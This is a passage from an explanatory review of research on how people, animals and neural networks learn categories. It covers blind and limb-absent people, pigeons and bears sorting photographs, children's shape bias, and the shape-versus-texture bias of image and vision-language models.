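People can also learn shapes by touch, and shape mattered a great deal in the 1976 experiments. *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex* (Xu, Vignali and colleagues, 2023) found that a region towards the back of the brain represents the shapes of objects similarly in blind and sighted people. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* (2025), blind adults did a task with 11 geometric shapes by touch, and they tended to make the most errors on the shapes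 that sighted adults found hard by eye (R² = 0.54). A blind person can therefore learn by touch that chairs have similar shapes, but not that elephants do.

A person can also know a feature without using it to form groups. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. This matters for category utility because the feature lists behind it count a feature in full if people mention it at all. Two people could list the same features for a lemon and still group it differently.

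### Recognising actions one has never performed

People born without hands can show whether someone needs to have performed an action to understand it. According to motor simulation theories, people understand what others are doing by unconsciously imitating their movements, which someone who has never had the limb should be unable to do. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested people born with absent or severely shortened arms in eight experiments. Despite some variation, they perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people did. Like other people, they saw a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it was, except when that would have put the arm in an awkward position. They seemed to know what arms can comfortably do without having had typical arms.

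In one experiment, five of these people watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar. They saw 14 versions of each clip, from shortest to longest, and after each one they said what they thought she was doing. The researchers recorded how long a clip had to be before each person recognised the action, and the five did as well as the comparison group. In another experiment, they saw only dots of light at an actor's main joints. Three of the five were worse than expected at recognising arm actions, but the other two were not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took this as evidence that vision alone can be enough to recognise actions, even from such poor displays.

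*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) revised this conclusion, adding three people to bring the limb-absent group to eight, compared with 27 controls. On the mimed actions, the limb-absent group did no worse than the controls, needing a median of 4.3 steps of lengthening compared with 4.7. But with the dots, the seven people who had legs recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls. For actions that did not depend on the arms, such as walking backwards, they recognised 18 and the controls 17. The eighth person, who had neither arms nor legs, was worse than the controls at both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

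Bodily experience therefore seems to help people recognise actions when there is little to see, but they can usually recognise them without it. This limits how much the basic level could depend on motor programmes. A person who has never played a guitar with their hands still recognises guitar playing, and so can learn that guitars share that use. But the experiments measured how well people recognise actions, not how they group objects.

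### Hands and tools in the visual system

One area of the visual system responds strongly to pictures of both hands and tools, although the two look different. People might acquire this overlap by watching their own hands use tools. In *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) scanned the brains of five people born without hands while they looked at pictures of hands, feet, tools and large objects such as tables and refrigerators. Four of the five showed the overlap, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How the brain handles tools* (2017). Caramazza concluded that experience plays a "rather minor" role compared with organisation that evolution has determined.

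The result is good evidence that the overlap can develop without experience of using tools by hand. We can learn little from it about the concept *hammer*, since two people could use the same brain area and know different things about hammers. An area that responds to tools in general also doesn't help explain why people prefer "hammer" to "tool".

### Limits of these natural experiments

The samples are very small. If four of five people show the overlap, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of all such people who would show it runs from about 28% to over 99%. Vannuscorps and Caramazza warn that their earlier method of comparing one person with a control group had only about a 60% chance of detecting a deficit of two standard deviations, which would put someone below about 98% of controls. Testing a few more participants changed the result for the dot displays.

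People described as "born without hands" also have very different bodies. Of the first five people in the action experiments, three had at least one complete or partial hand, and one of those three had two typical hands attached just below her shoulders. Such people have some experience of using hands, but not of making the arm movements in the clips.

Many people born without hands use their feet instead. In the brain-imaging study *Limitations of compensatory plasticity* (2017), by the same three researchers, five participants reported using their feet for at least 92% of the tools they used, including cutlery, so they had motor programmes for using forks with their feet. The brain area that normally controls the hand responded more to the shoulder and abdomen, which neighbouring areas control, than to the foot. But Georgetown University reported in 2025 that other areas typically involved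 in using tools by hand are active when people born without hands use tools with their feet. Some of the brain's organisation for action may therefore depend on what a movement achieves rather than on which limb makes it. If so, typical concepts in these people would show that people can form such concepts without hands, but not that they can do so without handling things.

Blind people still have touch and hearing, and their brains may adapt. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally processes vision responds to language, which may give them extra resources for understanding sentences. They could reach the same understanding as sighted people in a different way, so their success doesn't prove that sighted people understand sentences without using vision.

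Both groups also learn to speak from people with typical bodies. A blind child who hears "dog" for poodles and terriers, and rarely hears "animal" or "poodle", learns the basic level from those words, whatever she can perceive herself. The chairs, cups and other objects around her also fit typical human bodies.

Finally, people born without sight or without hands still inherit brains that evolved in ancestors who could see and had hands. If evolution prepared the human brain to treat tools as a distinct kind of thing, it did so in ancestors who held them. Caramazza's interpretation would then be evidence against the claim that each person builds concepts from their own bodily experience, but not against the claim that human bodies explain why human concepts are alike. A mind without such ancestors would lack both the bodily experience and the prepared brain.

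Apart from sample size, these limits mostly make the groups look more similar than they would if they differed only in bodily experience. The remaining differences, such as those for bears and birds, are therefore more informative than the similarities. Unfamiliarity may still explain some of these differences, since blind participants rated the animals as less familiar than sighted participants did.

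### Testing the preferred level

None of these studies measured which level of a taxonomy blind or limb-absent people prefer. Kim and colleagues found signs that blind and sighted people share everyday classifications of animals, but say they did not design their tasks to test this.

A direct test could repeat the 1976 naming experiment by touch. Blind people and blindfolded sighted people would each handle a kitchen chair, an apple or a model of a dog and name it. They could also hear a name at one of the three levels and confirm as quickly as possible whether it matched the object. The objects should include things blind people use daily and animals they know mostly from what others say. If the basic level depends on which features a person can detect, any shift towards broader names should appear mainly for those animals.

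Researchers could collect descriptions of how people who use their feet in place of hands sit on chairs, eat with spoons and hammer nails, then count the movements shared within categories at each level. If the number still rose sharply from *tool* to *hammer*, the movements would group in the same way even though people made them with different limbs. If the sharp rise came at a different level, researchers could check whether the names these people prefer had shifted to that level too.

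Even these experiments would not remove the influence of words that people already know. To do that, experimenters would have to teach blind and sighted people new names at three levels for unfamiliar objects, as Murphy and Smith did with invented tools. Some objects could differ most at the middle level in ways that only sight reveals, such as colour, and others in ways that touch reveals too. Under both the world-structure and shared-body explanations, the two groups should prefer the same level for objects whose differences can be felt, but might differ for objects whose differences can only be seen. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need to compare people who perceive the same features but use the objects differently, such as people with and without hands who learn to use the same new tools.

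## At what level do pigeons and other animals learn categories?

People born without sight or without hands still inherit human brains and learn their words from people with typical bodies. Pigeons do neither, and they don't sit on chairs the way people do. If pigeons can still learn the category *chair*, then learning it doesn't require experience of sitting.

Pigeons cannot name objects, so researchers give them food for sorting photographs correctly and then test them on photographs they have never seen. A pigeon may have memorised the photographs it was trained on, but sorting new ones correctly suggests that it is responding to something the members of the category have in common.

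### Sorting photographs for food

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland began this research in 1964 by rewarding pigeons only for pecking at slides that showed people, according to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*. The pigeons also sorted new slides correctly, as Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues recount in *Concept Learning in Animals*. In later studies, pigeons learned to pick out trees, water and even fish photographed underwater, which they had probably never seen.

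In 1988, Bhatt, Wasserman and two colleagues gave pigeons a task modelled on a parent pointing at a picture book and asking "What is it?" Each pigeon saw a photograph and chose one of four keys, which stood for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. The pigeons trained on ten photographs of each. After reaching 80% correct, they averaged 81% on these photographs and 64% on new ones. Guessing would give 25%. Other pigeons learned to sort people, flowers, cars and chairs without ever seeing the same photograph twice. They averaged 70% correct on days 41 to 50 of training.

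Seeing more examples of each category slowed pigeons' learning but improved their accuracy on new photographs. Pigeons that saw one example of each category reached 70% correct in six days, compared with 11 days for those that saw four and 22 days for those that saw 12. The three groups then scored 27%, 45% and 62% on new photographs.

### Groups that nobody rewarded

The pigeons might have learned these categories from the food rewards, or they might already have seen the similarities within each one. Wasserman and colleagues tested this by training some pigeons on arbitrary groups, each a mixture of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. After about 40 days, these pigeons were right 44% of the time, compared with 79% for pigeons trained on the human categories. So pigeons can learn arbitrary groups through food rewards, but much more slowly.

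Astley and Wasserman found more direct evidence in 1992. They rewarded eight pigeons for pecking at 12 photographs from one category, such as people, but not for pecking at 48 others, which included 12 different photographs from the same category. Those 12 received 43% of the mistaken pecks, although the pigeons were not rewarded for treating them like the first 12. They would have received 25% if all 48 had looked equally similar to the rewarded photographs.

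Monkeys make similar mistakes. Sands, Lincoln and Wright trained rhesus monkeys to move a lever one way if two successive pictures were identical and another way if they were not. The monkeys tended to confuse one fruit with another, human faces with monkey faces, and trees with flowers.

The world-structure explanation is, in brief, the psychologist John Anderson's proposal that minds have their structure because the world has its structure. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that natural selection had given people and other animals an innate sense of which things are similar. The two ideas are compatible, but in Quine's the animal's inherited senses matter as well as the world, so a pigeon's vision could shape its categories even though it has no hands.

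### Three levels of abstraction

These categories were all at one level, so the results do not show whether animals find that level easiest. Roberts and Mazmanian (1988) compared three levels. The narrowest categories each contained a single species, such as kingfishers. The intermediate task was to tell birds from non-birds, and the broadest was to tell animals from non-animals.

*Concept formation in American black bears, Ursus americanus* (Vonk, Jett and Mosteller, 2012) reports that pigeons and squirrel monkeys had most difficulty with the intermediate level. Both learned to distinguish animals from non-animals accurately but failed to learn the category *bird*, even with additional training. If every animal found the human basic level easiest, *bird* should have been the easiest to learn, since it was basic for the American students in the 1976 experiments. Pigeons may still be able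 to learn a category of birds, since in a 1990 study by Cook, Wright and Kendrick they learned to distinguish sketches of birds from sketches of mammals.

Vonk and colleagues tested three captive black bears on a touchscreen. In each trial, a bear touched one of two photographs with its nose or paw and got food for choosing the right category. Each category had three or four sets of photographs. A bear moved on to a new set after getting at least 80% correct in four consecutive sessions of 20 trials, or at least 90% in two. The table averages the three bears' results. The middle column leaves out the first set, when the bears were still learning which category earned food.

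| Photographs to tell apart | Correct in first session with a new set | Sessions needed per set |
|---|---|---|
| Black bears and humans | 68% | 16 |
| Polar bears and other bears | 69% | 20 |
| Primates and hoofed animals | 73% | 18 |
| Carnivores and other animals | 73% | 30 |
| Animals and other things | 67% | 27 |

The bears did about equally well with new photographs at every level, but needed more sessions for the two broadest comparisons. Learning speed also differed greatly between bears. Dusty, who started with the broadest comparison, needed an average of 15 sessions per set to learn to pick out animals, while Brutus, who started with the narrowest, needed 38. Vonk and colleagues suggest that long practice on narrow categories may make broad ones harder to learn. But each bear did the tasks in a different order, so the gap could equally be due to individual differences between Dusty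 and Brutus. Brutus also had a break of more than a year while learning to pick out animals.

The bears partly relied on memory. When Vonk and colleagues mixed old photographs from all the tasks, two of the three bears immediately chose the previously rewarded ones more often than chance. When the researchers mixed new photographs from all the categories, no bear beat chance at first, and the bears needed 36 to 45 sessions to learn the set. The bears learned coherent categories faster than this mixture, which suggests that they were not just memorising photographs.

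Apes did not show a consistent pattern either. The young gorilla in *Natural concepts in a juvenile gorilla (gorilla gorilla gorilla) at three levels* (Vonk and MacDonald, 2002) had some difficulty with the intermediate level, whereas orangutans learned it quickly. On the more abstract problems, chimpanzees did not transfer what they had learned to new photographs. Vonk and colleagues say that researchers have tested too few individuals to compare species.

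These experiments also define levels differently from the naming experiments with people. Vonk and colleagues equate the intermediate level with the human basic level, but people shown a photograph of a zebra or a baboon seldom say "hoofed animal" or "primate" and would probably use a narrower name. The bears' results therefore provide little evidence about whether bears would favour categories such as *horse* and *monkey*.

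### The same photographs at two levels

Lazareva, Freiburger and Wasserman (2004) avoided this problem by using everyday categories and having pigeons sort the same photographs at two levels. On some trials a pigeon saw a photograph and four buttons, one each for cars, chairs, flowers and people. On others it saw the same photograph and two different buttons, one for cars and chairs and the other for flowers and people. The researchers called these broad groups artificial and natural.

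Guessing gives 25% correct with four buttons and 50% with two, so they converted the scores to a measure called *d′* ("d prime"), which is zero for guessing at either level. A *d′* of 1.8, for example, corresponds to 78% correct with four buttons and 89% with two.

The four pigeons learned both tasks. They learned to separate cars from chairs in significantly fewer sessions than they learned to group them together. With flowers and people, they did slightly better with the broad group, but the difference was not reliable. The pigeons also often confused flowers with people. When they chose the wrong one of the four buttons for a flower or a person, they chose the button for the other 47% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For cars and chairs the figure was 30.5%.

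Lazareva, Soto and Wasserman (2010), in *Effect of between-category similarity on basic level superiority in pigeons*, tested whether similarity explained the difference. They suggested that similarity between categories makes them easier to group but harder to tell apart. To keep training from affecting their measure of similarity, they used eight other pigeons that had never learned to group the photographs. They rewarded each pigeon for pecking at photographs from one category and recorded which unrewarded photographs it pecked by mistake, much as Astley and Wasserman had done. From these mistakes they calculated a distance between each pair of categories, with smaller distances for pairs that the pigeons confused more.

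Chairs were closest to flowers and furthest from cars. Lazareva and colleagues then trained four new pigeons with different broad groups, putting cars with people and chairs with flowers.

| Pair behind one broad button | Distance | Level learned faster |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and chairs (2004) | 0.81 | Basic |
| Flowers and people (2004) | 0.65 | No reliable difference |
| Cars and people (2010) | 0.58 | Broad group |
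| Chairs and flowers (2010) | 0.44 | Broad group |

The level that the pigeons learned faster changed with the grouping. In 2010 the photographs were the same and "chair" was still a basic-level name for people, but the pigeons now learned "chair or flower" before "chair". This fits Murphy's view that a level is basic when its categories are informative and distinctive. It also fits the constructed example of category utility, in which moving distinctive features from the middle level to the broad one changed which level was best.

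The pattern is based on four pairs of categories and four pigeons in each experiment. The distances for cars and people and for flowers and people did not differ significantly, though the results for these two pairs did. The procedure may have favoured the broad groups. Each broad button was correct on 16 trials in a block of 64 and each basic-level button on only eight, so the pigeons had twice as much practice with each broad button. This difference in practice makes the basic-level advantage for cars and chairs more convincing and the broad advantage for the other pairs less convincing, but it cannot explain why the pairs differed.

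### Learning from shared features

Zentall and colleagues explain pigeons' categories with two ordinary principles of learning. In *discrimination*, an animal learns to respond differently to things that lead to different results. In *generalisation*, it responds to a new thing as it does to similar things it already knows. Soto and Wasserman have proposed a formal model of this kind. On such an *associative account*, a pigeon learns links between the visible features of photographs and the keys that bring food, without needing to know what a chair is for.

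The rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for learning in animals shows how this could work. Suppose that a photograph of a chair has one feature shared by all chairs and one that no other photograph has. The pigeon's tendency to peck the chair key is the sum of the links between that key and the features in view. After each rewarded peck, every one of those links grows by

change = r × (1 − sum of links)

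where r is the speed of learning, here 0.25. The links start at zero, so the first chair raises both of its links to 0.25. The second chair has the shared feature, with a link of 0.25, and a new feature with none. Both links grow by 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, which brings the shared feature's link to 0.44.

A third chair that the pigeon has never seen therefore starts with a tendency of 0.44, from the shared feature alone. The first chair now has a tendency of 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69. The pigeon recognises new chairs but does better with familiar ones, as Bhatt's pigeons did.

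The same rule explains the other results. If some chairs belong to one key and some to another, as in the arbitrary groups, the feature they share becomes linked to both keys and no longer helps the pigeon choose. If chairs and flowers share features, what the pigeon learns about chairs helps it with flowers when both belong to the same key, and misleads it when they belong to different keys. Cars and chairs share fewer features, so the pigeon has to learn the two halves of the broad group almost separately.

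Pigeons can group things that don't share features. In an experiment that Zentall and colleagues describe, pigeons learned to choose the same shape after seeing either a red light or vertical lines. They then learned to choose a new shape after the red light, and most of them also chose it after the vertical lines, without being trained to. Things can therefore become equivalent because the same action is rewarded for both, which resembles Brown's idea that people treat things as equivalent because they use them in the same way. A pigeon could learn a broad category like *furniture* this way if tables and beds led to the same result for it.

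### What pigeons show about sitting

In its strong form, the shared-body explanation implies that a creature with a different body could not acquire the concept *chair* at all. The pigeons' success is good evidence against this if having the concept means being able to pick out new chairs. A defender could reply that the pigeons learned only what chairs look like, and that the concept also includes sitting. Even if that is true, appearance is enough to pick out chairs, and it does not depend on whether the observer sits in them.

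On the weak reading, a creature with a different body could learn *chair* but would seldom use it. The pigeons' success doesn't count against this, because the experimenters gave them food for using the category. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that pigeons have also learned to distinguish cubist from impressionist paintings, and benign from malignant breast tissue. That is no reason to think they sort tissue this way when left alone.

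The pigeons in these experiments also saw chairs only alongside cars, flowers, cats and people, which all look very different from chairs. No pigeon had to tell a chair from a stool or a small table, where knowing how people use them might matter most. This problem is worse in a study of rats, which had to distinguish chairs from flowers and cars from humans. As *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* points out, the rats could have succeeded by telling living things from non-living ones, without a category for chairs. Pigeons could not have separated chairs from cars this way, since both are non-living.

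### Photographs made by people

People took the photographs and decided which ones belonged together. They photograph chairs upright and from angles that show their parts, which may make chairs look more alike than they would to a bird on the floor or overhead. Dittrich, Adam and colleagues (2010) also note that researchers have not sufficiently settled how far pigeons connect photographs with real things, so a pigeon might be sorting patterns on a screen without taking any of them to be a chair.

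Animals could also rely on colour or background. Vonk's bears could have picked out polar bears largely by their white colour. Lazareva and colleagues controlled for both cues by placing every object on the same grey background and giving each category the same eight main colours. They also made the objects roughly equal in area.

*Effects of stimulus manipulations on visual categorization in pigeons* (2006), a follow-up with the 2004 pigeons, found that mirror images made no difference but that the pigeons sorted upside-down photographs less well. Inverting a photograph leaves its colours and the object's area unchanged, so the pigeons must also have been using something about shape or arrangement. *Effects of stimulus duration and choice delay on visual categorization in pigeons* (2009) found that the same pigeons had most trouble separating flowers from people when they saw the photographs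 only briefly. Similarly, Macé and colleagues found that people need longer to distinguish a dog from other animals than to detect an animal.

The mistakes pigeons make without being trained to group anything are the best available clue to the categories they would form on their own. The eight pigeons in the 2010 study mostly confused chairs with other chairs, as they would if they shared the human category. They confused chairs with flowers next most often, and with cars least often. A person asked to divide the four kinds of photograph into two groups would be more likely to put chairs with cars, since both are man-made. Pigeons and people may therefore agree on *chair* but disagree about broader categories.

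## Do children and neural networks generalise names by shape?

A child who hears someone call an object a "chair" has to guess which other things the word covers. Young children tend to extend a new name to things of the same shape before things of the same colour, texture or size. This *shape bias* leads them close to the basic level. Red chairs, metal chairs and doll's-house chairs all get the name, but lamps and beds don't, because they have different outlines. But like motor programmes, the bias does not explain why people say "chair" and not "kitchen chair".

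### Daxes

In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed preschool children a roughly U-shaped wooden toy and called it a "dax", an invented word whose meaning the children could not have learned elsewhere. According to Scientific American, they then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and others matched in size and texture but not shape. The researcher either showed the children one toy and asked "is this a dax?" or showed them two and asked which was a dax. The children mostly chose toys of the same shape, even when the texture or size differed, according to Macmillan's *Shape bias*, a textbook figure adapted from the study.

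Children at 17 months do not yet consistently generalise names by shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested whether learning names produces this tendency. In seven weekly laboratory sessions, eight 17-month-olds played with four pairs of unfamiliar objects called wifs, zups, daxes and lugs. The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in everything else. The experimenter named each object at least ten times per session. Eight other toddlers had no training.

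In week eight, the trained toddlers heard a familiar name, such as "zup", and had to find another zup among three new objects. One matched the original zup only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. They chose the shape match 88% of the time, compared with 36% for the untrained toddlers and 33% expected from guessing. A week later, the researchers used new names for objects that none of the children had seen. The trained toddlers still chose by shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained toddlers. Over the eight weeks between two vocabulary checks, parents reported an average of 41.4 new object names for trained toddlers and 13.8 for untrained toddlers. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

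The parents of trained toddlers might have started naming more things at home, so a second experiment tested this with three groups of eight. One group repeated the original training. The second played with the same pairs but never heard names for them, and the third learned names for pairs that matched in colour or texture. Only the first group later extended new names by shape, 65% of the time compared with 32% and 34% for the others. Its vocabulary of object names also grew fastest.

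The toddlers who heard no names had still noticed the objects' shapes. When they later heard "zup" for an object they had played with, they chose an object of the same shape 62% of the time. But they did not conclude that names in general go with shapes. Smith and colleagues argue that children learn this rule from the names they already know. Their evidence is that adults judge most of the categories named by children's first 300 nouns to be well organised by shape. The groups were small and the vocabulary counts came from parents, but the controls make it hard to explain the result by extra attention alone.

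### Attention or beliefs about kinds

According to this account, hearing a name automatically directs a child's attention to whatever property has gone with names before. Smith, Jones and Landau argue that this is enough to explain the experiments with invented words. They also argue that a deliberate strategy could not explain how reliably young children learn categories, because children that young do not control their attention reliably. Children learn to attend to both shape and texture when an object has eyes, and to texture or colour when the new word is an adjective.

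Others think that children take a name to refer to a *kind* of thing and use shape as a clue to the kind. In one experiment, ten-month-old infants, who were younger than the toddlers who had not yet developed a shape bias, expected two objects to make the same sound if they had the same name and different sounds if they had different names, whatever the objects looked like. Later experiments also found that the original ones had overestimated how much preschoolers rely on shape. If someone shows children what an unfamiliar artefact does, and this explains why it is built that way, they may extend its name to an object with the same function even if another object looks more similar.

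The training study does not settle whether toddlers who learn that names go with shapes have formed a habit of attention or have learned that shape is a good clue to what kind of thing an object is. Either way, they learned the bias partly from the nouns adults use, which already group things of similar shape. It could therefore pass from adults to children through language, as Brown thought the categories themselves do. An artificial learner given the same nouns might acquire the bias too.

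### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), programs that recognise images by combining small local patterns, rely more on shape or texture. The researchers used 1,280 *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another.

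People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories, such as cat, chair or car. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same images. They had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with 1,000 labels. Many of these labels are narrower than the 16 categories, so the researchers converted answers such as "tabby cat" to "cat". The experiment therefore could not show which level a network would favour. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

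shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all four more often gave the texture's label.

A network can learn many ImageNet labels without using an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 70% of ordinary photographs. They then re-rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on these pictures, its top five guesses included the correct class only 10% of the time.

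A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the ordinary photographs with the same labels. Its five-guess accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6%, down from 92.9%. Training on both sets and then again on the ordinary one recovered the lost accuracy.

### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the texture in a cue-conflict image fills the background as well as the object, which gives it more weight. The texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. The buttons people clicked had silhouettes on them, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

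Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted smaller shapes by using a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping most edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered photographs. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

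| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when shuffling broke up small shapes, and much less when smoothing reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture. People, by contrast, kept 76% of their accuracy under the same shuffling. They also kept 97% when the overall shape was disrupted, so they did not depend heavily on it, even though they nearly always choose shape when it conflicts with texture.

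In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in images, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the cue-conflict set, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people often cannot tell what the texture is, they prefer shape partly because it is easier to recognise.

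The score also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right for 8% of images and the texture right for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score also depends on which labels are allowed. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of the networks' labels, CNNs averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture. When they allowed only the preselected categories, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. The ratio of these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the preselected ones. Both results show a bias towards texture, but an exact percentage means little by itself.

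### Seeing like an infant

Infants see blurred images at first, with little colour and poor sensitivity to contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated this development when training neural networks. They used measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 to filter the training photographs, which gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail. They then tested the networks on unfiltered images.

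Lu and colleagues' main training set had 1.5 million photographs with 565 basic-level labels. A ResNet-50 trained on sharp photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and labelled 63% of test images correctly. Three versions trained on the infant-like schedule had shape biases of 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The first was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65%. For comparison, Lu and colleagues give human shape biases of 0.88 for children aged four to six and 0.96 for adults.

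To find out which change mattered, they simulated the development of each ability separately and in combination:

| Abilities that improved during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None (sharp photographs throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Blur alone had little effect, although earlier researchers had mostly emphasised it. The contrast filter removes the weaker components of an image, which mostly carry texture, and leaves the stronger ones, which carry the overall structure of objects. A network's shape bias was weaker when Lu and colleagues showed it the same degrees of filtering in random order. Each row of the table comes from a single trained network, so the small differences between rows may be due to chance.

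These results suggest a version of the shared-body explanation that does not involve hands or sitting. People's eyes and brains mature in similar ways, which might push all of them towards shape before they know many names. But Lu and colleagues warn that their filters do not accurately reproduce what infants see, and their main networks, unlike infants, received a correct label with every photograph. People born blind also represent the shapes of objects much as sighted people do, so poor early eyesight cannot be the only way people learn about shape.

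### Architecture and language

Training affects shape bias more than architecture does, at least in these comparisons. Modern training raised the accuracy a ResNet-50 kept after local shuffling from 28% to 62%, close to the 64% of a vision transformer, which has a very different design. When Lu and colleagues trained eight other architectures on the infant-like schedule, shape bias rose substantially in all of them. But architecture may matter too, because some recent networks, such as MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy after local shuffling.

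Networks that learn from language as well as images are more like people. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, came closest to people in the comparison by Burgert and colleagues. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that CLIP had a shape bias of about 60% on the cue-conflict images. They also tested *vision-language models*, which combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% when they chose from a list of categories.

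The difference between CLIP and the older networks may not be due to language, because CLIP also had different training images and, in the versions tested here, a different architecture. Adding a language model to an image network that had already learned from text had little consistent effect. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with the image networks they were built on. Shape bias differed reliably in only four of the models. It was higher in two and lower in two, by at most 9.5 percentage points.

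Gavrikov and colleagues also changed the models' shape bias by rewording the prompt, moving it as low as 49% and as high as 72% with no significant loss of accuracy. Steering a model towards texture was often easier than steering it towards shape. The image network must therefore have passed on information about both cues, and the prompt affected which one determined the answer.

### New names for vision-language models

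Cue-conflict images test names that a model already knows, but researchers have also taught models invented names, as Landau, Smith and Jones did with children. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025), three models learned, for example, that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. Overall, the models favoured shape over colour, and in these naming tasks they did so more strongly with pictures than with written descriptions. With text examples, models gave more weight to whichever property came first, so "color red and shape cube" led to more answers based on colour than "shape cube and color red". The size and direction of these effects varied between models and tasks.

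Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared five vision-language models with 30 people. They generated pictures of 90 things, some familiar, some hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and some entirely new. They gave each thing an invented name and then changed its picture in up to 20 steps, for example by removing a part or altering the texture. The people and the models rated from 1 to 7 whether the original and the changed version could share the name.

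People and models reacted most strongly to added or missing parts and deformed shapes, and much less to changes of colour or background. Their ratings correlated at about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the type of change. But the models kept the name for longer. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

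Part of this leniency may come from a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the smaller models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. In a sample of 100 test pictures, 18 also contained noise or unwanted changes. The five models date from 2024 and 2025 and three are small, so newer ones may behave differently.

By the last step, people were also about two points less willing to keep the name for an entirely new object than for a familiar one, while the models treated the two much alike. Tür and colleagues suggest that people believe a familiar kind of thing keeps its identity when its surface changes, whereas the models mostly respond to how similar two pictures look. If they are right, the older dispute about children also applies to the models, which have something like the attention to shape but not the beliefs about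 kinds.

### The same labels, different features

Labels alone cannot determine which of these features a network learns. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error on labelled examples:

average error = (1/n) × Σ error(answer to image i, label of image i)

The formula depends on whether each answer is right, but not on why. Suppose that every elephant in a set of photographs has both an elephant's outline and an elephant's skin, and nothing else has either. One network could learn to identify elephants by outline and another by skin, and both would have an average error of zero. Category utility could not distinguish the two features either, because features that occur in exactly the same objects contribute equally to it. A network will tend to learn whichever feature is easier to use given its architecture, its training images and their order.

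Lu and colleagues trained two of their networks on the same photographs with the same 565 basic-level labels. The networks had similar accuracy, 63% and 65%, but their shape biases were 0.34 and 0.70, so accuracy alone would not show that they relied on different features.

For this reason, a network that correctly labels thousands of photographs of chairs may not share people's concept of a chair. The network and people agree on objects like those in the photographs, where shape, surface and setting go together. To test whether they also agree on other objects, researchers need examples that separate these features, such as a sponge dax or a cat with elephant skin.

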